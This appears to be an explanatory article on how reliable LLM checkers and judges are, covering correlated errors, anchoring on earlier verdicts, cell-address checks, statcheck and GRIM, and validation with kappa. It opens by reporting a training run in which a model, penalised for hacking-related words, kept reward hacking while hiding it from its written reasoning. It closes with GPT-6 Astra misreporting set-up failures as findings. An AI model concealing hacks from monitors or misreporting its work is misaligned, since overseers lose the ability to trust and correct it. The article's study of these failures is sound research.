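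The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026). During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs of hacking track the number of hacks, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

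In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline. This was one small run, separate from any production model, and even at its end the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks. But developers of checkers could cause the same problem. If they penalized a checker for admitting that it had skipped some rows, it might keep skipping them but learn not to admit it.

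Models may also need to write down less of their reasoning as they improve. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that the ability to reason without writing it down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, when a model learns from large amounts of text. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Some models are also good at controlling what their written reasoning contains. Cheng reported in October 2026 that Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored higher on a test of this ability than any newer model.

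### What a reader can infer from a checker's reasons

Written reasons can expose a mistake, especially when the table leaves little room for interpretation. To accept the false claim "B beats A on both datasets", a checker has to misstate a score, skip a comparison or stretch the meaning of "beats", and a careful reader with the table can notice any of these. In one of Zaman and Srivastava's examples, a model had correctly answered that a computer needs a closed electrical path. After a hint suggested "open", it wrote that the path must be unobstructed and therefore open. It didn't mention the hint, but anyone who knew about circuits could see that the argument was wrong.

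A cue can also lead to reasoning with no visible fault. In another of their examples, a model was asked what environment a desert had been in ancient times, given that scientists had found fossilized wood there. It first answered "desert". After the professor suggested "forest", it switched to that answer and correctly explained that the wood shows trees once grew there. But the model had changed its answer because of the hint, and it might have followed a bad hint just as readily.

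If a checker's reasons contain no error and mention no outside influence, a reader can conclude that the stated argument holds, but not that the checker was free of such influence or looked at everything it should have. A better way to find out whether a detail affects the verdict is to run the checker with and without it and compare the results. This takes extra model calls and only tests influences that someone has thought of. Where possible, it is simpler to leave out details that should not matter, such as the authors' names or an earlier reviewer's opinion.

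## How errors pass through a verification pipeline

A checker works from whatever the earlier steps pass to it, so it can reason correctly and still reach a wrong verdict. Suppose the paper with the earlier table of Methods A and B states, "B wins on Dataset 1 and at least matches A on average." B does win on Dataset 1 (73.1 against 71.4), but its mean is 69.65 and A's is 69.70, so the table refutes the sentence. Because the means differ by only 0.05, one small error at any step can lead the checker to conclude that the table supports the sentence.

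| Step | Small error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | B's 66.2 becomes 66.3 | B's mean is (73.1 + 66.3) / 2 = 69.70, which matches A's |
| Claim splitting | "At least matches A on average" loses "on average" | The checker looks at Dataset 1, where B wins, and accepts both parts |
| Finding the cells | A's mean uses B's 66.2 instead of 68.0 | A's mean falls to (71.4 + 66.2) / 2 = 68.80, below B's |
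| Calculation | Both means are rounded to 69.7 | A tie counts as a match |
| Judgment | One true part is enough for "supported" | The checker accepts the whole sentence |
| Summary | The verdict is "refuted", but the report calls the methods "level on average" | The reader takes the claim to be true |

The rounding error is especially hard to notice. The judging step receives 69.7 for both means and correctly concludes from these inputs that B matches A, and a reader who calculates the means to one decimal place will probably agree. The outcome also depends on the rounding convention, because a program that rounds halves to the nearest even digit turns 69.65 into 69.6 and still refutes the claim. Keeping all the digits until after the comparison avoids the problem.

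The step that writes the report may not catch an earlier mistake either. Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Makes the Decision?*, tested a published security system in which a detector picks out suspicious computer activity and a language model writes an attack report about it. They gave the model all 26 candidates, 18 of them harmless, and it reported every one as an attack. It did so even after they removed the alarming wording from the prompt and asked for an explicit verdict. They used a small Llama model instead of the model the system was built for, which may do better.

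One study's main test used a pipeline that spots money laundering in Bitcoin transactions. A language model judged each case and gave reasons, but a fixed rule could also flag a case by itself. By the study's measure of credit, the fixed rule accounted for about 94% of the flagging, so the judge's reasons explained little about why the pipeline had flagged a transaction. The judge could also fail without anyone noticing. When its prompt was too long for the server's 4,000-token limit, it returned no verdict in 70% of cases, and the pipeline went on flagging transactions without it.

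### Adding up small errors

If a claim depends on six cells and a model reads each one correctly 98% of the time, the chance that it reads all six correctly is 0.98⁶, or 89%. For a claim about 40 cells, the chance is 45%. At 99.8% accuracy per cell, which is closer to how well current models copy values, these chances rise to 99% and 92%.

This calculation assumes that every cell is equally easy to read and that one misreading doesn't make another more likely. In practice, misreadings often occur together, such as when a model reads a whole row one column off. For six cells the assumption matters little. All six would be right 98% of the time if the errors always occurred together, and 88% of the time if two never did. These figures are the chances that every input is correct, but the verdict can still be right when an input is wrong, as it was in about two-thirds of Qwen3-8B's misreadings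 on SciTab.

A common remedy is to add a second checker. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of errors and the pipeline reports an error if either one flags it. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of errors. But suppose the second checker sees the first one's verdict and simply follows it in 60% of the cases where the first has missed an error. In the other 40% it judges for itself and misses its usual 10%. The share of errors that both miss is then

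0.10 × (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.10) = 0.064

or 6.4%. The second checker catches only about a third of what the first one missed, instead of nine-tenths. It still adds its own false alarms, too. If each checker wrongly flagged 10% of correct items independently, the pair would flag 19%.

### Checkers that make the same mistakes

Two checkers can make correlated errors even if neither sees the other's work. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

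Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for judges, which had to pick the better of two chatbot answers. Their main group of ten judges consisted of five small open models with two prompts each. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21. To show what this costs, they calculated an effective number of judges,

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* the average correlation. For the ten judges it is only 3.5.

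Better models made more similar mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two checkers each miss a share *p* of errors, and their misses have a correlation of *ρ*, they both miss *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.10 and *ρ* = 0.56, that is 6.0%, almost as high as the rate with the checker that copies its colleague in the example above.

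Some of this correlation may come from errors in the reference labels. If 3% of the labels were wrong, three good judges would all appear to err on those items. For judges that are right 92% of the time, that alone would make shared errors more than four times as common as they would be if the judges erred independently. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping labels at random barely changed the correlation, but they report this for the ten weaker judges, whose many real errors would hide the effect.

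*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. On the coding tasks, GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict and the other two too lenient. However, a low overlap doesn't establish that the errors are independent. If two independent checkers each erred on 10% of items, both would be wrong on only about 5% of the items that at least one got wrong.

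Mixing strong and weak models gives more independent votes, but not necessarily better verdicts. When Hossain and colleagues added five open models to six frontier ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But on the same data, a majority vote of the mixed group was right 91.5% of the time, while a vote of GPT, Claude and Grok alone was right 93.3% of the time.

### Taking another model's account as evidence

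Showing a checker another model's reasoning can make it less reliable. The reasoning may contain the error that the checker should find, but the checker tends to treat it as further evidence, like the judge that accepted a misread count of silver medals. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) measured the effect on 14 judges. They rejected wrong answers 12.7 percentage points less often when the answers came with an ordinary, plausible explanation than when they came alone. Deliberately persuasive explanations had no larger effect (12.5 points). With a supporting explanation, the judges accepted more than a third of the answers they had called "definitely incorrect" without one. They accepted only 10% of these answers when the explanation offered no support.

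When a model sees other models' answers, the content of their reasoning seems to matter less than it should. In one experiment in *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), GPT-4o was told that it had given a correct answer and then saw other models choose a wrong one. It adopted the wrong answer in 64% of cases when it saw only their choice, in 78% when the choice came with invalid or irrelevant reasoning, and in 87% when it came with wrong reasoning specific to the question. The researchers picked questions on which GPT-4o was easily swayed, so these rates are higher than usual, but the differences between them are still informative.

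Reading another model's reasoning can also help. The same study looked at 487 cases in which a model kept its answer after reconsidering alone and after seeing its peers' answers, but changed it after reading their reasoning. In 146 cases the answer went from wrong to right, in 166 from right to wrong, and in the other 175 from one wrong answer to another. Batra, Thukral and Kumar (2026) found in *Who Convinced Whom?* that debate between models was slightly more accurate than a majority vote taken before it. But after debate, all the models agreed on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than when each reconsidered alone. These errors are the worst kind for someone who treats a unanimous verdict as settled.

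*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) argues that a model that cannot tell whether an answer is right is unlikely to judge the reasoning behind it reliably, so a checker may fail to discard reasoning that is wrong. Research from January 2026 also found that judges have accepted failed work because of the worker's own account of it.

A later step can also ignore a correction. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) had twelve open models check TabFact claims by writing a database query for the table and then giving a verdict. They then edited the query, for instance by swapping two columns, and asked for the verdict again. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, gave a first verdict that matched its own query in 66% of cases. In 56% of cases, both its first and second verdicts matched the corresponding query. Across this and three other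 tasks, most models followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that fixed one.

Correcting the misread 66.3 to 66.2 halfway through a pipeline may not change the verdict. The team had turned off Qwen's extended reasoning, and models that use it may follow corrections better.

### Auditing the reasoning before using it

Agents, models that carry out a task over many steps, store their conclusions and build on them, so an unsupported conclusion can affect everything that follows. *Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes SAVER, a system that tries to catch such conclusions before the agent acts on them. A model answers the same question in four styles, such as listing its assumptions first or its evidence first. SAVER keeps two answers whose reasoning differs in structure and checks each step for six kinds of fault, including missing assumptions,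 circular arguments and contradictions. It then rewrites only the faulty steps and checks again, for up to ten rounds.

In one example, the question was how many people an arena could seat. One draft gave an estimate of 3,500 to 4,000 and a final figure of 3,700 without any source. The audit flagged the guess, and the repaired version used the exact figure from a retrieved document.

The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. All figures are percentages.

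| Method | Exactly correct answers | Steps flagged as unsupported | Chains with no flagged fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 38.3 | 27.4 | 24.9 |
| Debate between models | 43.1 | 23.9 | 36.7 |
| SAVER without the audit | 43.8 | 26.7 | 42.7 |
| SAVER without the repairs | 44.0 | 37.6 | 33.7 |
| SAVER | 43.7 | 9.1 | 81.4 |

SAVER's reasoning has far fewer flagged faults, but its answers are no more accurate than without the audit or the repairs. The drop in faults is also hard to interpret, because Yuan and colleagues counted faults with the same audit that SAVER uses to revise its reasoning. A system that revises its text until an audit finds no more faults will do well on that audit. People or an unrelated checker would have given a more independent count.

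Yuan and colleagues call the result "faithful" reasoning, but they measure whether each step is supported, which is closer to groundedness. They did not test whether the repaired steps produced the answer. An audit like this might still be useful in a pipeline that passes reasons to later steps, since it would remove an unsupported figure like 3,700 before it reached them. All the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and none of the tasks used tables.

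### What people notice in flawed reasoning

At the end of most pipelines, a person reads the verdict and the reasoning behind it. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how well people spot faults in a model's reasoning. Each of 800 online participants saw one moral scenario with a picture, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the model's reasoning. The reasoning was either sound or had one planted fault, and its tone was hedged, neutral or confident. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system.

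| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| A missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| A contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| An invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

About 60% of participants missed an omission, even though they had just been asked to look for errors. Participants who missed a fault of any kind rated their trust in the system at 3.12, almost as high as those who had read sound reasoning, while those who noticed a fault rated it at 1.99. A confident tone lowered the share of participants who reported an error from 47.0% to 40.5% but did not change trust in the system.

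Moral scenarios are a hard test because, unlike tables, they often have no agreed answer and nothing to look up. But readers can easily miss a skipped comparison in a table too. Omissions were the most common fault Park and colleagues found in the reasoning that six models produced on their own.

Models had the same weakness as people, and how many omissions they caught depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. A model judge caught 31% of the omissions when asked generally to find errors, and 79% when the prompt listed the possible types of error. With both prompts, it raised false alarms on 20% of the sound reasoning. When asked specifically about omissions, it caught 90% of them but also raised false alarms on half of the sound reasoning.

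Explanations can still help people. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 72.5% of the time with a model's explanation and 48.5% with its prediction alone. The model was right 60% of the time, so participants with explanations did better than they would have by always following it, but they corrected fewer than half of its mistakes.

### Hiding the earlier verdict

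The simplest way to stop a checker from copying an earlier verdict is to withhold the verdict. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues tested the effect of showing one in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), using marketing messages that people had labelled as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older model had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these when it saw only the message, but 11.3% when the prompt also gave the old label and described the task as a repeat attempt. On another 219 messages, the prompt presented a randomly chosen wrong label as the earlier verdict. GPT-4.1 had labelled 167 of these correctly on its own, and it switched 17 of those (10.2%) to the wrong label.

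Telling the model to disregard the earlier verdict cut these switches to 4.3%. In a separate test, where GPT-4.1 scored a summary, the same warning did not reduce the effect of an earlier score, and asking for step-by-step reasoning increased that effect. Leaving out the earlier verdict is therefore safer than asking a checker to ignore it, especially since checkers often don't mention the cues that influence them.

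A first checker's verdict can still influence a second checker that never sees it if the first checker also chose the evidence. In the money-laundering pipeline, Chaughule and colleagues hid a risk score from the judge, but the model that gathered the evidence had already seen it. The evidence still reflected the score, for instance in how many wallets that model had looked up. One judge, Qwen2.5 14B, flagged 72% of the lawful transactions with high hidden scores and 37% of those with low ones.

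The same thing would happen with tables if the second checker received only the cells the first had picked. Given just 73.1 and 71.4, it would also accept "B beats A on both datasets". To catch the error, it needs the original sentence and the whole table.

Hiding another model's reasoning from a checker also prevents that reasoning from correcting the checker's mistakes. A reasonable compromise is to have the checker record its verdict before it sees the other model's reasoning, then compare the two verdicts and investigate any disagreement. Discussion between similar models seems a poor substitute. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports that, in most comparisons with a statistically significant difference, models that exchanged reasoning did no better than models that reconsidered alone, and often did worse. Comparing separate verdicts does not catch errors that both checkers make independently,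 such as those Hossain and colleagues measured.

### Asking for cell addresses

A pipeline can require the checker to give each number with its address in the table, such as "Method A, Dataset 2: 66.2". A few lines of code can then look up the cell, find 68.0 and reject the reasoning. Row and column names are probably better addresses than row and column numbers, because models did badly when Ho and colleagues asked for numbered cells. The lookup should use the original table where possible. If extraction has turned 66.2 into 66.3, a lookup in the extracted copy will confirm the error.

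An address shows that a value exists, but the value can still be the wrong one to use. Chaughule and colleagues found the same limit with quotations. They kept the facts of each money-laundering case but replaced the relevant regulations with ones that did not apply. Llama 3.1 8B still flagged 90% of the real violations. In 50 of its 123 flags under the replacement regulations, it gave a word-for-word quotation from one of those regulations as the reason. The pipeline's citation check passed every quotation because the text was genuine.

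A checker can likewise compare B's 66.2 with A's 71.4, which come from different datasets, and give the correct address for each. Code could catch this by requiring both cells to come from the same column. It could also require an address in every column when a claim says "both" or "all", which would expose a skipped comparison. However, someone has to write such rules for each kind of claim, and the model still has to recognize which kind it is checking.

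### Recalculating with code

Code removes arithmetic errors, but it doesn't always make verdicts more accurate. In *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification*, Du and colleagues compared plain step-by-step reasoning with two methods that let the model run SQL database queries or Python. The table shows GPT-4o's macro-F1 before any tuning of the instructions.

| Claims about | Step by step | With SQL | With Python |
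|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia tables (TabFact) | 89.6 | 90.3 | 90.8 |
| Computer-science papers (SciTab) | 69.1 | 62.8 | 62.3 |
| Public health (PubHealthTab) | 87.2 | 87.3 | 86.7 |
| Other scientific tables (MMSci) | 63.7 | 66.2 | 65.4 |

Code did clearly worse on SciTab, where many claims are vague or need information from outside the table. A program needs an exact condition to test, and a claim like "B is competitive with A" does not provide one. Du and colleagues found that Python-based checking was often too strict about numerical comparisons. The model also tended to hard-code table values in its program, so it could copy the wrong cell and then calculate correctly with the wrong value.

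Some errors came from code that didn't run. Only 42% of Qwen3-32B's database queries on SciTab succeeded. Better instructions raised the model's Python score on SciTab from 57.5 to 69.3, close to its best step-by-step result of 68.6, so part of the disadvantage of using code comes from how the model uses it.

Code is more useful for tying the verdict to the calculation. Somov and colleagues had a tool run the model's query and return the verdict, which eliminated nearly all the cases where models failed to follow an edited query. A correction from 66.3 to 66.2 would then reach the final verdict. *From Tables to Quantified Statements* (2026) similarly turns each model-written statement about a table into a Python function that runs on the source table. Neither approach guarantees that the query or function means the same as the sentence it came from.

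### Two checks with fixed rules

Some deterministic checks need no language model because they test whether reported numbers are consistent with each other. The program statcheck, which psychologists developed for papers in their field, finds statistical results written in a standard format and recalculates their p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. Suppose a paper reports t(28) = 2.20, where 28 is the degrees of freedom, which depends on the sample size. The two-sided p-value is about 0.036. If the paper gives p = 0.36 or p = 0.004, at least one of the numbers must be wrong.

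Statcheck has to allow for rounding. A reported test statistic of 2.20 can stand for anything from 2.195 to 2.205, so p-values of 0.036 and 0.037 are both acceptable. A reported p-value of 0.018 is half the expected value and would be right for a one-sided test, so a person should check it before calling it an error. Extraction errors can also cause false alarms. If the conversion from PDF turned 2.20 into 2.02, statcheck would calculate 0.053 and flag a correct result.

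The GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means) checks whether a reported mean is possible. If 25 people answer a question with whole numbers from 1 to 7, their answers must add up to a whole number. A mean of 3.47 would need a total of 3.47 × 25 = 86.75. The nearest possible totals, 86 and 87, give means of 3.44 and 3.48, so 25 complete answers can't have a mean of 3.47. With 100 or more answers, every mean with two decimal places is possible, so the test can't detect errors.

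The same reasoning applies to accuracy scores, because accuracy is the mean of items marked 0 or 1. Method A's 71.4 can't be the percentage of 250 test items it got right in a single run, because that would be 178.5 items. The nearest possible scores are 71.2 and 71.6. An average over several runs could be 71.4, however, so the checker needs to know how the authors calculated the score.

Both tests miss any error that leaves the numbers consistent. An invented mean of 3.48 passes GRIM, and statcheck accepts a correctly calculated p-value from a test that was wrong for the data. Every remedy described here can also miss a wrong choice of calculation. Suppose the claim refers to the weighted average mentioned earlier, with Dataset 1 counting ten times as much. B's average is then (10 × 73.1 + 66.2) / 11 = 72.5 and A's is 71.1, so the claim is true. A program that takes the unweighted mean will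 read the right cells and correctly calculate 69.65 for B and 69.70 for A, but it will wrongly refute the claim every time.

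## Measuring a checker against human annotators

A checker that always takes the wrong average gives the same wrong answer on every run, so rerunning it does not reveal the mistake. Researchers usually use a *validation study* to measure how often a checker is wrong. People label some of the same items, and the researchers compare those labels with the checker's verdicts. The result depends heavily on who the people are, what they see and which items they label.

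### How a validation study works

Annotators for a specialized task need the expertise to do it themselves. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (He, Bian and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models could identify whether reports of medical trials followed CONSORT, a list of what such reports should include. Ten methodologists with postgraduate training in epidemiology or biostatistics labelled 150 trial reports on 37 items each. Two of them labelled each report independently, and a senior colleague settled their disagreements.

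Labelling every item twice doubles the work, so some studies do it only for a trial run. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2025), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, examined whether the YouTube videos that Gemini 2.5 Pro cited supported its claims. Two annotators both labelled 49 claims, agreed on 87.8% of them, and then labelled separate sets. Their agreement rate is also a standard for LLM judges, since a judge that agrees with a person on 88% of similar claims is doing about as well as a second person would.

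Annotators should give their labels before they see the judge's verdict. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had models write more than a million encyclopedia articles and had another, GPT-4.1 nano, check the claims in them. Their human annotator saw each claim with the evidence and the judge's verdict, and said whether the verdict was right. Accepting a plausible verdict is easier than working one out, so this design probably raises agreement, as the hints on Horn and Keuper's rating screen may have done. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, avoided the problem by hiding the models' predictions and the existing labels from the annotator who tested their judges.

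If 5% of claims are wrong, a random sample of 100 will contain only about five errors, too few to measure recall. Researchers therefore often sample equal numbers of claims that the checker flagged and claims that it accepted. This measures precision well but distorts recall and specificity.

In the audit of Gemini's video citations, one annotator found 46 unsupported claims in a sample of 101. Gemini 3 Flash, one of three judges, had flagged all 46, along with 5 supported claims. This perfect recall may not hold for the full set of claims, because Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello balanced the sample using Gemini 3 Flash's own verdicts. The sample therefore included only 50 of the thousands of claims that this judge had accepted.

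Suppose the judge flags 5% of all claims. Out of every 1,000, it would flag 50, of which about 45 would be unsupported. The sample contained no misses among its 50 accepted claims, but this cannot rule out a miss rate of almost 6%, which would mean 55 missed errors among the other 950 claims. The judge's recall could then be as low as 45%. Its specificity would be better than the sample suggests, because it wrongly flagged 5 of the 55 supported claims in the sample (9%) but would wrongly flag only about 5 in every 900 or more supported claims overall. Researchers can correct for this by weighting the flagged and accepted items according to their real shares, but weighting does not make up for having too few accepted items.

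### Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement can look high just because most items have the same label. *Cohen's kappa* (κ) compares it with the agreement expected by chance, if two raters used each label as often as they actually did but their choices were unrelated:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

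Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, provide a striking example. They used a model's internal activity to produce short descriptions of the code it was about to write, and judges decided whether each description matched the code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the main judge and GPT-5 a cross-check. Twelve people labelled 130 of the descriptions, with these results:

| | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
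|---|---|---|
| Both people and judge accepted | 121 | 119 |
| People accepted, judge rejected | 1 | 3 |
| People rejected, judge accepted | 7 | 2 |
| Both people and judge rejected | 1 | 6 |
| Raw agreement | 93.8% | 96.2% |
| Kappa | 0.18 | 0.69 |

GPT-5 agreed with the people on 122 of the 130 items. The people accepted 122 items and GPT-5 accepted 128, so by chance both would accept 122/130 × 128/130 = 92.40% of items and both would reject 8/130 × 2/130 = 0.10%. Expected agreement is therefore 92.50%, and

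κ = (0.9385 − 0.9250) / (1 − 0.9250) = 0.18

GPT-5 rejected only one of the eight descriptions that people had rejected. A judge that accepted everything would also have agreed with the people on 122 items, but its kappa would be 0.

Claude's raw agreement is only about two points higher, but it recognized six of the eight items. Eight items are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends up to 53% for one in eight, and from 35% to 97% for six in eight.

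Kappa changes with the share of items that are wrong. A judge with 90% recall and 90% specificity has a kappa of 0.80 if half the items are wrong, but 0.43 if only 5% are. Kappas from data with different error rates are therefore hard to compare. A low kappa also does not show whether the judge misses errors or raises false alarms.

### Misses and false alarms

Counting the two kinds of mistake separately is more informative. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello had three judges compare each claim with the video's transcript, title, description and upload date. The table shows how the judges' verdicts differed from the annotators' labels. A miss is an unsupported claim that a judge accepted.

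| Judge | Annotator 1, 102 claims | Annotator 2, 101 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 mistakes in total | 0 misses, 5 false alarms |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 misses, 12 false alarms | 1 miss, 5 false alarms |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 14 misses, 6 false alarms | 7 misses, 3 false alarms |

GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast had similar raw agreement with Annotator 1 (82.4% and 80.4%), but GPT-5.2 mostly raised false alarms and Grok mostly missed errors. This difference matters over the full set of 11,943 claims, where the share judged unsupported ranged from 3.7% to 18.7% depending on how strict the judge was.

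Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello think GPT-5.2 applied the label "overstated" to borderline claims that Annotator 1 was willing to accept. If so, some of its false alarms are disagreements about what counts as overstated. All three judges agreed more with Annotator 2, but the annotators labeled different claims, so the difference in agreement could come from either the annotators or the claims.

#### Contradicted or just not mentioned

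The judge in *LLMpedia* labelled each claim "supported", "refuted" or "insufficient", meaning that the evidence did not settle it. Saeed and Razniewski had an annotator check 99 verdicts based on Wikipedia and 30 based on other websites, with each set split equally among the three labels. The annotator agreed least often with "refuted", at 81.8% for Wikipedia and 70.0% for the other sites. Agreement on the other two labels was between 87.9% and 93.9%. The usual difficulty was deciding whether the evidence contradicted a claim or did not mention it.

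The exact rates are doubtful. An agreement rate of 81.8% on the 33 "refuted" verdicts from Wikipedia means the annotator confirmed 27 of them, but the paper also reports that the annotator labelled only 24 claims "refuted" in total. For the other websites, it reports 93.3% agreement on "supported", which is impossible with ten claims. The general finding still holds, because if the total of 24 is correct, agreement on "refuted" is even lower.

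Saeed and Razniewski argue that the judge's mistakes largely cancel out, because the annotator labelled 37 of the 99 claims "supported" and the judge 33. But a third of the judge's verdicts in that sample were "refuted", whereas on the whole encyclopedia written by GPT-5 mini only 1.2% were "refuted" and 68.4% were "supported". If the annotator confirmed 29 of the 33 "supported" verdicts, as the agreement rate implies, the true share of supported claims in the encyclopedia would be about 68.4% × 29/33 = 60%. Supported claims that the judge put in the other two groups could raise it to at most 62%. The judge could therefore overstate the share by six points or more, even though its errors roughly balance in a sample with equal numbers of each verdict.

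#### Noticing what is missing

In the CONSORT study, sixteen models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, classified each item as one the trial report complied with, one it failed to comply with, or one that did not apply. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the two best, had an accuracy of 80.6%, compared with 69.7% for labelling everything "compliant". Its F1 score was 0.887 on compliant items, but no model had an F1 above 0.385 on non-compliant items, the ones a reader most needs to know about.

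The models often treated missing information as a sign that the item did not apply. For example, under CONSORT, trial reports should describe important changes to the methods. When a report didn't mention any changes, models tended to answer "not applicable", while He and colleagues counted the omission as a failure to comply. The models' answer is defensible if nothing had changed. Models also commonly accepted a description of how the researchers generated a random sequence as proof that they had kept upcoming assignments hidden from the staff enrolling patients, which is harder to defend.

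The answer format may have made the models look worse at finding omissions. The prompt required them to list only the items that were non-compliant or not applicable, so any item they overlooked counted as "compliant". Requiring a verdict on every item would have distinguished overlooked items from misjudged ones. The models also received no tables or figures, which may have contained some of the information.

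He and colleagues report a kappa of 0.280 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is too low for its accuracy of 80.6%. Because 69.7% of items are compliant, the agreement expected by chance cannot exceed 69.7%, so that accuracy implies a kappa of at least 0.36. Perhaps they averaged kappa over separate checklist items. The scores for each label are better evidence of the models' weakness than either overall figure.

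### When the human labels are wrong

All these comparisons treat the human label as correct. Zhang and colleagues tested that assumption with four sets of model-written summaries that already had human labels. A summary is usually defined as "faithful" (grounded, in the sense used earlier) only if the source supports every sentence, but they suspected that annotators often accepted summaries that were mostly right.

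Five open models judged each sentence separately, and Zhang and colleagues combined the verdicts into a strict score and an average score. The strict score is 0 if any sentence is unsupported and 1 otherwise. The average score is the share of supported sentences. A three-sentence summary with one unsupported sentence therefore gets a strict score of 0 and an average score of 0.67. If annotators had followed the definition, their labels should correlate better with the strict score.

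The table shows the correlations for the largest judge, Qwen3-32B. It also shows how many summaries that people had labelled faithful contained a sentence that all five judges flagged, and how many of those sentences an annotator confirmed as errors after rereading a sample.

| Set of summaries | Correlation, strict | Correlation, average | Summaries with a flagged sentence | Errors confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
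| AggreFact-CNN | 0.39 | 0.41 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 0.19 | 0.24 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 0.40 | 0.41 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 0.39 | 0.47 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

The average score did better for all five judges on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval. Results on the other two sets were mixed, and the differences were small.

Unreliable judges could produce the same pattern, because a single false flag changes the strict score from 1 to 0. A judge that wrongly flagged 10% of sentences would reject 57% of eight-sentence summaries that had no errors. Zhang and colleagues therefore had a person label 492 sentences and calculated how many mistakes a judge could make before its errors could explain the pattern. All five judges made fewer mistakes than that.

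The confirmed errors are more direct evidence that many of the labels are wrong, although the annotator who confirmed them reread only flagged sentences and so had reason to expect errors. It is less clear that people were averaging, because annotators who applied the strict rule but overlooked some errors would produce similar labels. Labelling one sentence or claim at a time should help in either case.

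Errors that annotators miss lower the measured specificity of a checker that catches them. Suppose 10% of the items that people labelled correct contain an error, and a checker catches 90% of those errors while wrongly flagging 5% of the truly correct items. It would flag 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 13.5% of the items labelled correct, so its measured specificity would be 86.5% instead of 95%. A checker that wrongly flagged the same share of correct items but missed the same errors as the annotators would score higher.

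Different groups of people can also reach conflicting results with the same procedure. Huidrom and Belz (2025), in *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, looked at three human evaluations, each of which other teams had repeated twice. In every case, one repeat agreed strongly with the original and the other did not. In an evaluation of fact-checking explanations, the correlation with the original scores was 1.00 for one repeat and −0.54 for the other. That evaluation compared only three systems, so one change in their order could greatly change the correlation. But the disagreement also appeared in an evaluation of ten systems that summarized basketball games, where a simple template system came first in one repeat and last in the original.

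Huidrom and Belz suggest using language models to decide which repeat to believe. Several groups of models agreed with each other and with the original results, which makes a faulty repeat the more likely explanation. But models can share mistakes, and it would be circular to use them to choose among human results and then validate the models against those results.

### Models judging their own work

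Replacing annotators with a model can introduce another bias, *self-preference*, a model's tendency to favour its own output. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from the group's own work and that none met the standard it sets for employees. A model that favoured its own output might not notice that it had fallen short of such a standard.

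*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a model misjudging its own results in an earlier round of the tests. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. People at Epoch recognized that the failures came from a flaw in the set-up. A model checking its own report could easily have repeated the misinterpretation, even without any preference for its own work.

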